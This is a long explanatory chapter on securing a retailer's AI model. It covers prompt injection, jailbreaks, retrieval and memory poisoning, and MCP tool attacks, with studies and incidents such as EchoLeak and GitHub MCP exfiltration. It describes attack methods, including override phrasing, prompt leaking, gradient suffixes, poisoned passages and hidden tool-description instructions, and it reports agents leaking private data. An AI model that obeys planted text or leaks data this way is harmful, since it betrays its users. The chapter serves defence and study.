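The retailer's first assistant took text only from staff, and a person read every draft. A public chat window removes both protections, because customers write directly into the model's context and receive answers that nobody has checked. The retailer wants the assistant to discuss only garden furniture, so it puts its own instructions before the customer's text.

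In 2022, many developers were building products on GPT-3 by combining their instructions with the user's text. For a translation service, a developer wrote an instruction to translate, pasted the user's text below it and sent both to the model as one block. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and many more people began testing the limits of a model's safety rules. Users could now attack either the developer's instructions or the safety rules just by typing.

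### The discovery of prompt injection

On 3 May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about prompt injection. He had found that in classification tasks, the text GPT-3 was supposed to sort could override the instruction to sort it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and on 19 May Preamble sent ideas for reducing the risk. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September.

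On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which the developer's prompt was to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a silly phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them.

The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name. A Twitter user had used the same words in May, but Willison's post popularised them. He soon added a live example, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. People quickly got it to threaten the president and recite its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work and to write as "we".

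*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Cefalu with the first report of prompt injection and Goodside with making the flaw public. But Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) had submitted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, a paper on the flaw, six days before Goodside's tweets. Private disclosure normally gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, but four months after Cefalu's email reporting this one, the attack still worked on a model that OpenAI was selling.

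### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro measured direct prompt injection in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each for a small application such as a grammar corrector, and put hostile text where the user's input would go. The attacks tried either to make the application abandon its task and print a chosen phrase (goal hijacking) or to make it reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking).

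"Ignore Previous Prompt" (2022) tested goal hijacking, in which an attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase. It built each attack from three parts and varied them one at a time: a command to ignore the earlier text, a row of characters to separate the attack from that text, and the phrase to print. Adding a ten-character separator raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. Attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time when the phrase was "Kill all humans" and 70% when it was harmless. Prompt leaking, in which the model reveals its instructions, was harder. Asking GPT-3 to print its instructions worked in only 2.9% of attempts, but asking it to spell-check them worked in 12.1%, and a variant with the word "instead" worked in 23.6%.

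Perez and Ribeiro picked the best attack settings using the same 35 example prompts they tested on, so their 58.6% success rate is a poor estimate of how often the attack would have worked on live products. The newest version of GPT-3 was the most vulnerable, with success rates on older versions between 13.8% and 30.5%, and they concluded that more capable models may be easier to attack. That is plausible, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better. But they appear to have tuned the attack on the newest version, which would exaggerate the difference.

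The result with the harmless phrase is the useful one for an operator, because testing whether a shop's assistant can be made to say something vile will underestimate how easily a customer can make it say something polite that costs the shop money, such as an offer of 40% off.

### Why escaping doesn't work here

On a login page vulnerable to SQL injection, an attacker can type characters that end the username and start a new database command. Web developers have two standard defences. Escaping marks those characters so that the database reads them as part of the name. A parameterised query is safer because the application sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so nothing in the name can become a command.

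Goodside tried something close to escaping by having the user's text put inside quotation marks in JSON, a data format with strict rules about where a piece of text ends. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that contained what looked like a finished translation, followed by a request for the next one. Software that reads JSON would treat all of this as one piece of text, but GPT-3 doesn't apply JSON's rules. It predicts what is likely to come next, and another request is quite likely after a finished translation.

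Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of parameterised queries, with one slot for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model for editing text already had separate slots, but injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought this solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models of the time.

Blocking suspicious phrases does not reliably prevent prompt injection, because an attacker can always find another wording. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but cannot fully fix this one, so they should design systems to limit the damage. He adds that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around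 2010 and became rare only after years of breaches had led to better defaults, even though a reliable fix was available.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

A jailbreak attacks rules that the model learned in training, so it can succeed even when the developer's prompt is empty. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks and tested attacks based on them against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

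The first cause is competing objectives. Training teaches a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt where refusing conflicts with the other two. One such prompt asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model does so because the opening is harmless in itself. Text that begins this way rarely turns into a refusal, so the most likely continuation is now the harmful answer. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to about seven of 32 harmful requests under this attack. It answered about two when the required opening was just "Hello!", so most of the effect came from the particular wording.

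The second cause is that safety training generalises less widely than the model's abilities. Models learn from a vast range of text, including odd formats such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Safety training uses far fewer examples, probably almost none of them in Base64. When the 32 harmful requests were written in Base64, GPT-4 complied with about a third of them, replying in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoded requests, which protected it from this attack. Each new ability can therefore open a way around the safety training, and Wei and colleagues expect that larger models alone won't solve the problem. A simple filter won't solve it either if it can't read everything the model can.

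Combining techniques worked much better than using one. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. It did about as well on 317 further requests that the team had not looked at while designing its attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by testing whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed together.

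Training a model to resist a known attack helped against that attack. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on three-quarters of 32 harmful requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. Each of the 32 harmful requests also succeeded with at least one of the other attacks.

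Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, even if it was inaccurate, so their figures measure how often refusals failed and not how much a criminal would have learned.

### Automated suffix search

People wrote most of these attacks by hand. Zou and colleagues (2023) showed that a program could find new ones by adding a short string of tokens, a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. If x is the request and y is an opening that agrees to it, the program looks for the suffix s that makes the opening most likely:

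choose s to maximise log Pr(y | x, s).

The program starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens. It uses an open model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find replacements that might make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish, but it has the same effect as asking the model for an enthusiastic opening. Once the model has agreed to a request, it tends to carry on.

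Some suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones, which weakens query limits as a defence. Natanzi and Tang suggest limiting the queries of attackers who adapt to a model's responses. That would slow a search run against the provider's own endpoint, but not one that runs on the attacker's computer and sends the provider only the result.

### How recent models fare

The most widely quoted recent figure, an attack success rate of 92%, comes from the network equipment company Cisco. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 1,024 single messages and was also attacked in multi-turn conversations, where another language model wrote the attacks and adapted them to the replies. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's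 goal.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

A conversation lets the attacker split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, escalate gradually, or rephrase after a refusal. A model that evaluates each message separately can miss where the conversation is heading. Part of the gap may come from the extra attempts a conversation allows.

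Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low conversation score to Google's emphasis on safety. That explanation doesn't fit well with its single-message score, which was slightly worse than the average of 13.1%. Gemma-3-1B is by far the smallest model in the table, so it may have failed to follow the more elaborate attacks, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64.

Cisco repeated the 92% figure in its *State of AI Security 2026*, as Help Net Security reported in *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, but the tests date from 2025. The more recent *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models in May. Single-message attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.2%, and its rate rose to 11.2% for attacks made over a conversation. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. But attacks on all three of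 Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversation than in single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of any model tested, at 7.9%.

The conversation score of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money or time may not realise that this can also weaken the model's refusals.

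Cisco sells the product it used for the open-weight tests and recommends buying such protection. A language model judged whether the attacks in those tests succeeded, and it may have made mistakes. The closed-model study tested models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have, and averaged fewer than 100 conversations per model. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The exact rankings deserve little weight, but the two studies give good reason to distrust a safety score based only on single messages.

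### Training models to rank instructions

Since the interface can't separate instructions from data, developers try to teach the model to tell them apart. Instruction hierarchy training uses examples in which instructions from two sources conflict, and rewards the model for following the source with more authority, much as in Chu's ranking of sources. The training also needs examples without a conflict, such as a customer asking the retailer's assistant to reply in Spanish when the retailer never mentioned Spanish. The assistant should follow that request.

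Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 this way in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They reported that it became much more robust, including against kinds of attack left out of the training, with little loss of general ability. This is an improvement on GPT-3, which did not follow Goodside's warning, and it makes casual attacks less likely to work.

Ranking instructions by source still doesn't create a boundary, because an attacker can write text that imitates a higher-ranked source. In Conley and Chang's tests, templates labelled "System Prompts" were among the three most successful types of single-message attack. If the label means that they imitated a developer's instructions, models are still vulnerable to the impersonation that the ranking should prevent.

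The second cause of jailbreaks probably applies here too, because developers can train models on only so many kinds of conflict. The ranking also helps little when the operator has given no relevant instruction. If the retailer's prompt never mentions price matching, a customer who proposes it isn't contradicting the operator.

### What to keep out of the system prompt

Natanzi and Tang judge the harm from a leaked prompt by what is in it. Leaking general guidance on behaviour does little damage. Prompts should not contain credentials, private data, confidential procedures, or security rules that someone could bypass more easily after reading them.

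The retailer can safely include its opening hours, the tone it wants and a reminder not to promise discounts in the prompt. It should leave out its suppliers' prices and any phrase that staff can type to unlock a larger refund. The reminder about discounts is worth having, but it won't stop a determined customer. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce any rule that would cost money if broken.

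Defending against direct injection and jailbreaks becomes urgent once the assistant can act. If a customer talks an assistant without tools into approving a £500 refund, the approval is only text, and staff can still check the order before paying. If the assistant can call the refund system, the same conversation results in a payment. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get one right.

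He favours a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from someone has no more privileges than that person. The retailer's assistant can then look up only the current customer's orders, and the refund system checks every claim against the usual limits. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant can do little that the retailer's website wouldn't already allow.

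## Retrieved documents and stored memory

The retailer next connects its assistant to its product pages and past support cases, and lets it remember returning customers. Text from people outside the chat then reaches the model, including strangers' reviews on product pages and other customers' emails in old cases. Any of these people can use what they write to attack the next customer who asks about a product.

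### From a document to the context window

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Indexing software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long, because whole documents would fill the context window. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the text. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the k chunks (often five or ten) most similar to it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the chunk's vector t:

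similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|).

Some systems skip dividing by the vectors' lengths and use the dot product q · t, which favours long vectors. Suppose a question's vector is (1, 0), a genuine chunk's is (0.9, 0.3) and a planted chunk's is (3, 4). The genuine chunk ranks first by cosine similarity, 0.95 to 0.6, but the planted one ranks first by dot product, 3 to 0.9. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that systems using the dot product were easier to attack, particularly for someone who could inspect the embedding model.

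Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the candidates alongside the question and keeps the best. Finally, the application pastes the remaining chunks into the context window, usually under a heading that marks them as search results.

| Step | Who can influence it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and splitting documents | Staff, suppliers, reviewers, anyone who emails the company; for web search, anyone with a website | The text itself |
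| Embedding and storage | Whoever runs the embedding model or can write to the database | The vectors, and the text stored with them |
| Similarity search and reranking | The person asking; authors who guess what people will ask | Which chunks the model reads |
| Insertion in the context window | The developer; authors who imitate the developer's headings | How the model interprets a chunk |

Three of the four rows include authors, many of whom the operator has never dealt with. A document can contain an instruction that the model obeys or a false statement that it repeats. Retrieval can also leak private text without any hostile author. These weaknesses need separate defences. A filter that looks for commands will miss a false statement about a warranty, and defences against commands and false statements will do little to stop an index from showing one customer's complaint to another.

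### Planted instructions

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper pointed out that hostile instructions could also arrive through a web page that a search finds, an email that an assistant processes automatically, a public code repository, or text that a user copies from a hostile site. A short planted instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so anyone inspecting the page sees little of the attack.

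The team tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in parts of a page that the browser doesn't display. In one set, they told the model to learn the user's real name and persuade the user to follow a link, without raising suspicion. They suggested no topics or methods of persuasion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link that supposedly contained a personal code based on the name.

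One filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak into Bing Chat, but the model followed similar text planted in a web page. Another filter deleted plainly forbidden answers while Bing Chat was still writing them, but the model kept following the planted text in later replies.

These were demonstrations, and several used mock applications with prepared content, so they don't measure how often the attacks succeed. An attack on GitHub Copilot's code suggestions worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

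Later researchers did measure how often attacks succeeded, but they often put the hostile document directly into the context window, which skipped retrieval. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues ran the whole pipeline. They added text to Amazon product listings to make a model recommend them. The retriever passed ten listings to a reranker, which passed five to the model, which recommended three. When the attacked listing had originally ranked tenth, about a fifth of the attacks failed at the retriever.

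Blunt commands to ignore the task did worst at this stage. About 41% dropped out because the added text made the listing less similar to the shopper's query. Strings of tokens found by gradient search succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end. The attacks that still worked used persuasive text that another language model had written and refined. In a separate test, the reranker, which was also a language model, moved the hostile listings up the order and raised the success of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points on average.

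These tests used Qwen3-8B, which the team chose partly because it is easy to attack, so the success rates probably overstate the danger to stronger models. The filtering by relevance likely applies more widely. An attacker who wants to reach the retailer's customers would have a better chance with a review that is about the bench.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. According to the advisory, an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. Aim Security, which found the flaw, named it EchoLeak.

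The attacker sent an employee an email from outside the company, containing instructions for Copilot worded as though they were for the employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval could bring the email into the context window along with internal documents. The instructions told the model to put private information from that context into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address automatically, as it would for an image, which sent the information to the attacker.

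Microsoft used a classifier to catch such emails and restricted outside addresses, but Aim's researchers got past both defenses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its permission checks didn't help, because the employee was entitled to read every document involved. An employee who made no mistakes could still have lost data. Blocking the automatic request would have stopped this theft even if the attacker fully controlled the model, though the employee could still have leaked data by clicking a link.

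### Planted falsehoods

A document can mislead a model without giving it instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants a system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The attacker can add texts to the database but can't read it or query the system's model.

A planted text must meet two conditions to change the answer to a question. The retriever must rank it among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the text as context (the generation condition). To meet the generation condition, the attacker has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, and checks that a model reading the passage gives that answer. To meet the retrieval condition, the attacker puts the question itself in front of the passage, so that the retriever finds the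 text very similar to the question.

The table shows why both parts matter. In each case, the team planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the retriever returned five passages for each question.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
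| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database. The attack also worked on 91% of questions when the database held 8.8 million web passages, and on 95% of the first set of questions when it held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The attack worked even though the poisoned passages were a tiny share of the database, because the model read only five passages and nearly all of them were the attacker's. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five, the extra passages were clean and the success rate fell. An attacker therefore has to outnumber only the clean texts on one subject, which may be easy if there is just one such text.

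Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding more correct texts to the databases. They first re-ran PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o-mini in place of PaLM 2, which was no longer available, and it succeeded on 62% of questions. The rate fell to 11% with a moderate number of extra correct texts and 3% with a large number. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had introduced a newer attack, CorruptRAG, for an attacker who can plant only one text per question. One version presents the false answer as a correction that the latest data supports, so it reads like an honest update. The added texts reduced the success rate of a CorruptRAG variant less, from 88% to 50% with a moderate number and 20% with a large number.

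Adding correct text is an easy defence when an organisation already has plenty of material on a subject. But the retailer may have only one genuine page about the warranty on a particular bench, and copying it five times would fill the context window with repetition.

### Stronger retrievers and filters

Real systems split documents and rerank results, which many of the early tests left out. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question remains after splitting:

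signal retention = similarity of the best chunk / similarity of the whole document.

At a chunk size of 128, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. Rerankers reliably kept chunks only at about 0.70 or above, and every PoisonedRAG document fell below that. The team then designed an attack in which each part of the document is relevant and persuasive on its own. Its median was 0.81, and only 7% of its documents fell below 0.70. The main form of this attack requires open models similar to the target's. If the chunk size is in tokens, PoisonedRAG's low median must come from longer documents than the original attack used, because a question and a 30-word passage would normally fit in one chunk. Splitting is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who keeps the text short.

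Combining keyword search with vector search also helps against some attacks. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that this blocked every attack it tested that used a pair of gradient-tuned documents. But a text that opens with the user's question will rank high in a keyword search too. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), matching the query accounted for most of the damage to keyword retrieval. With a common embedding model, BGE-small, planted texts made only of the query were retrieved for every target. These results measure only retrieval, which achieves little without a persuasive passage: in PoisonedRAG, planting the question alone succeeded 3% of the time.

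Filters that inspect retrieved documents have performed very well in reported tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter called TrustRAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%. Accuracy rose from 27% to 68%, so more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong but not the ones the attacker wanted.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) argues that many such results depend on how the researchers built the poisoned texts. At least eight of 21 published evaluations used texts that contained the exact target question, which makes them easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. A filter called RAGuard missed 19% of the original passages and 76% of the shortened ones. The retriever still found 93% of the shortened passages. The 48% in the table above is much lower, probably because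 the retrieval set-up differed.

TrustRAG's first stage caught every one of a set of poisoned medical texts, but missed 83% of them once they were padded with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones. It also removed 24% of clean documents. Another filter, which looked for contradictions between documents, removed 42% of the clean ones and took more than seven seconds per query on a desktop processor. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many clean documents their filter removed at the setting they used, so a buyer can't tell whether those filters are good or reject nearly everything.

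Filters for planted instructions call for the same caution. Yin and colleagues found that no ready-made defence worked against all seven attacks. They then fine-tuned a small detector on a few of their attacks, and it reached an F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, of 97.3%. It may do worse on attacks that look different from the ones in its training.

### Text that retrieval gives away

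An index often loses the permissions of the documents it copies. The indexing software uses an account that can read everything, and the search tool then returns whatever is most similar to the question. An employee who asks about pay may get a chunk from a personnel file that they couldn't open directly, even if no one has attacked the model.

A careful operator checks each user's access rights when a question arrives, before choosing the top k chunks. If the system picks the top five chunks first and then removes four that the user may not see, the model has to answer from one chunk, and any permitted chunks ranked sixth to ninth never reach it. The thin answer can also hint that relevant restricted material exists.

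Vectors can reveal the text they were made from, though people sometimes treat them as safer than the text because they look like meaningless numbers. In 2023, Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that a program could recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The program guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the guess. Someone who steals an ordinary vector database may not need this method, because the text is usually stored beside the vectors. It matters when vectors are sent or stored without the text, for example at a hosting company or in a backup.

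Natanzi and Tang also note that an embedding can reveal information through its nearest neighbours. If a search page shows similarity scores, a visitor could enter "Mrs Patel returned a broken bench", and a very high score would suggest that the index holds a similar record. Removing the scores makes such guessing harder without inconveniencing ordinary customers.

### Memory that outlasts the session

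An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and loads them into later ones. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack can persist through this memory, using a mock chat application that could store text. In one session, the model followed a planted instruction to save part of the attack. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the saved text and followed the attacker's instructions again. The attack only made the model talk like a pirate, but a different payload could also have survived the reset.

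Zhang and colleagues studied agents that keep a database of past requests and solutions and use similar ones to guide new tasks. AgentPoison, an attack designed for such agents, and adapted document-poisoning attacks both had high success rates. The agents' extra steps gave little protection because the agents still chose examples mainly by their similarity to the request. These tests show what a malicious memory does once it is in the database, and Greshake's demonstration shows how an outsider can first get the model to write one.

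Research on attacks through stored memory still lags behind the products. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and hijacked tools still dominated, that corruption of stored state was a growing concern, and that current benchmarks don't adequately cover long tasks or agents that keep state. The following month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) listed four attacks on agents, including poisoned memory, that separate research teams had published within about ten days.

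Memory also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. An operator who finds a hostile review can delete it from the website and the index, but notes that the assistant wrote after reading it will remain. To find them, the operator needs a record of which documents were in the context window when the assistant saved each note. Without one, the safe option is to erase every note saved since the review appeared, including the useful ones.

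The number of conversations a bad note affects depends on who shares the memory and how long the note is kept. If a customer contacts the retailer once a month, a note in that customer's own memory affects about 12 conversations a year. If the note expires after 90 days, it affects about three. In a memory that all customers share, the same note could affect everyone who asks about the bench.

### Choices for an operator

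| Control | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who may write to the index | Staff time to approve documents; less material to draw on | One new document turns up in answers to many unrelated questions |
| Check permissions at query time | Slower searches; a constant need to copy changes in access rights | Answers cite files that the user can't open |
| Label the source of each chunk | A little space in the context window; work to record origins | The assistant presents a reviewer's claim as company policy |
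| Block outside images and links | Some useful links stop working | Logs show requests to unfamiliar addresses, often long ones |
| Review memories and let them expire | Staff time; customers have to repeat themselves | Odd behaviour recurs for one customer and stops when staff clear the memory |

For the retailer, the cheapest useful control is to block the routes by which data can leave the chat. Its chat window can refuse to load images from other websites and allow links only to its own pages and its delivery company. The retailer needs to choose the approved sites carefully, because a site that forwards visitors or loads outside content can still leak data. This control also doesn't stop planted falsehoods, since a wrong answer about a warranty can harm a customer without any data leaving the chat.

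Who can write to the index matters more for preventing falsehoods. The retailer can keep staff-written pages in one index and reviews in another, and answer questions about prices, safety and returns only from the staff pages. Reviews can still help answer questions such as whether a chair is comfortable. Past cases are harder to place because staff wrote half of each one and a customer wrote the rest. The retailer could index only the staff's summary, but an employee might paste the customer's email into it.

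Labels help most when ordinary software uses them, for example to keep reviews out of answers about returns. They are less effective inside the context window, because a hostile review can include a fake label. Even when a label is genuine, the model may still rely on the text under it.

The retailer could limit the assistant's memory of returning customers to a few fields, such as a preferred delivery day and the last order number, instead of storing free text. A field that accepts only the days of the week can't hold an instruction. The memory would omit details such as a customer's dog having chewed the last set of cushions, but staff could still find those in the case file.

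## Tools and connectors

The retailer now lets its assistant look up orders, issue refunds and send emails by itself, so an attacker who can insert text into the context window may be able to make it issue a refund.

### One tool call, step by step

A model can't run a program. It writes a request, and ordinary software around the model carries the request out.

Before the conversation starts, the application puts a description of each tool into the context window, including its name, what it does and which arguments it accepts. When a customer complains about a cracked bench, the model writes a request that names the refund tool and fills in the arguments, such as order 4471 and £180. The application then runs the refund program with the retailer's credentials. The program returns a result, perhaps a confirmation, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next.

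An attack can enter at each of these steps. The tool's developer writes its description, which the model treats as guidance on how to work. Any private data the model puts in the arguments goes to the tool's owner. The arguments can also exploit a bug in the program, as hostile text in a web form can. The result may include text from strangers, such as a note on an order, which can contain instructions just as a retrieved document can.

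Most of these attacks make the model a confused deputy that uses the retailer's authority on an attacker's behalf. The refund system checks that a request carries the retailer's credential, but it cannot check whether the model made the request because a customer's bench was broken or because of an instruction in a stranger's note. The log entry looks the same in both cases.

### From plugins to the Model Context Protocol

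OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A plugin's developer published a file that described a web service, and ChatGPT used the description to decide when and how to call the service. The file had one description for people and another for the model, so users could install a plugin without seeing the text the model would follow.

OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023. Developers usually wrote the functions themselves, so the function descriptions were about as trustworthy as the rest of the application.

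MCP made it much easier to use tools written by strangers. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), from the software security vendor JFrog, dates the protocol to November 2024 and explains that the earliest servers ran on the same machine as the application. Remote servers, which many applications can share, came later. A local server may be able to read the user's files, while a remote one receives data on a machine that somebody else controls and can change at any time. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP, according to the essay *The Model Context Problem*, and the Linux Foundation now governs it.

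### Poisoned descriptions

*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, described tool poisoning, in which a tool's developer hides instructions in its description. Invariant built a tool that added two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read a credentials file and a private login key, and to pass their contents in an extra argument while discussing arithmetic with the user.

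Invariant connected this tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked for a sum. Cursor sent the files after asking the user for approval, but the approval dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the key.

Invariant then connected a trusted email tool alongside the hostile adding tool, whose description now claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address. Cursor sent the user's email there, although the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this technique shadowing. It works even if nobody runs the adding tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together.

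Shadowing makes it risky to assess each server separately. A calculator looks harmless, but its author can influence a payment tool connected to the same agent. If n servers come from n different authors, there are n(n − 1) pairs of an author and someone else's server, or 2 pairs for two servers and 90 for ten.

Invariant's experiments showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it works. The MCPTox benchmark of August 2025 was designed to measure this, using 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers. *The Model Context Problem* reports success rates of 72.8% against o1-mini and above 60% against several other models, including GPT-4o-mini. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, as in Perez and Ribeiro's tests of GPT-3. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

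### An honest tool that returns hostile text

A tool with an honest author can still deliver an attack. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed this with GitHub's official MCP server, the connector in Willison's example of a complete lethal trifecta. The test account had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent.

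The account's owner asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server had worked as designed. It checked the owner's credential, which allowed access to the private repositories. Invariant therefore argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server, and that the system around the agent has to limit what it can do. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

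Invariant suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has read public issues then can't open a private repository until a new session starts. The rule blocks some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. It applies only to GitHub, so if the agent also has an email account, an attacker can still use an issue to ask it for the owner's mail.

### Flaws in the connecting software

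Some attacks on connectors don't involve the model. Many early applications could connect only to local MCP servers, and a program called mcp-remote let them reach remote ones. When mcp-remote connected, the server could supply the address of a login page, which mcp-remote then passed to the operating system to open. JFrog found that a hostile server could supply an address that Windows would run as a command, which gave the attacker control of the user's computer. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had less control over what those programs did.

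The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.6 out of 10 and lists JFrog as the organisation that assigned the record. The score describes the damage once a user connects to a hostile server, not how many people did so. An attacker on the same local network could also intercept an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server.

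This attack happens during connection setup, before the model has read any tool descriptions, so a better-trained model would not prevent it. Users needed to update mcp-remote, and an organisation could only tell them to if it knew who had installed it.

In April 2026, the security company Ox claimed that Anthropic's official MCP code had a weakness, and estimated that it could put up to 200,000 servers at risk. MCP software starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. Ox found web services that let users edit this configuration, which allowed them to run any command on the service's computer. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Ox ran commands on six live services. Anthropic replied that the code's behaviour was expected, because changing the configuration requires the user's permission.

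That reply makes sense for someone configuring their own laptop, who could run any command anyway, but it doesn't help a website that accepts configuration from strangers. Regardless of who should fix the official code, operators should treat the configuration as code and only let people edit it if they are already allowed to run commands on the machine.

### A server that turned malicious

Postmark is a service for sending email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published postmark-mcp, an MCP server for it, on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

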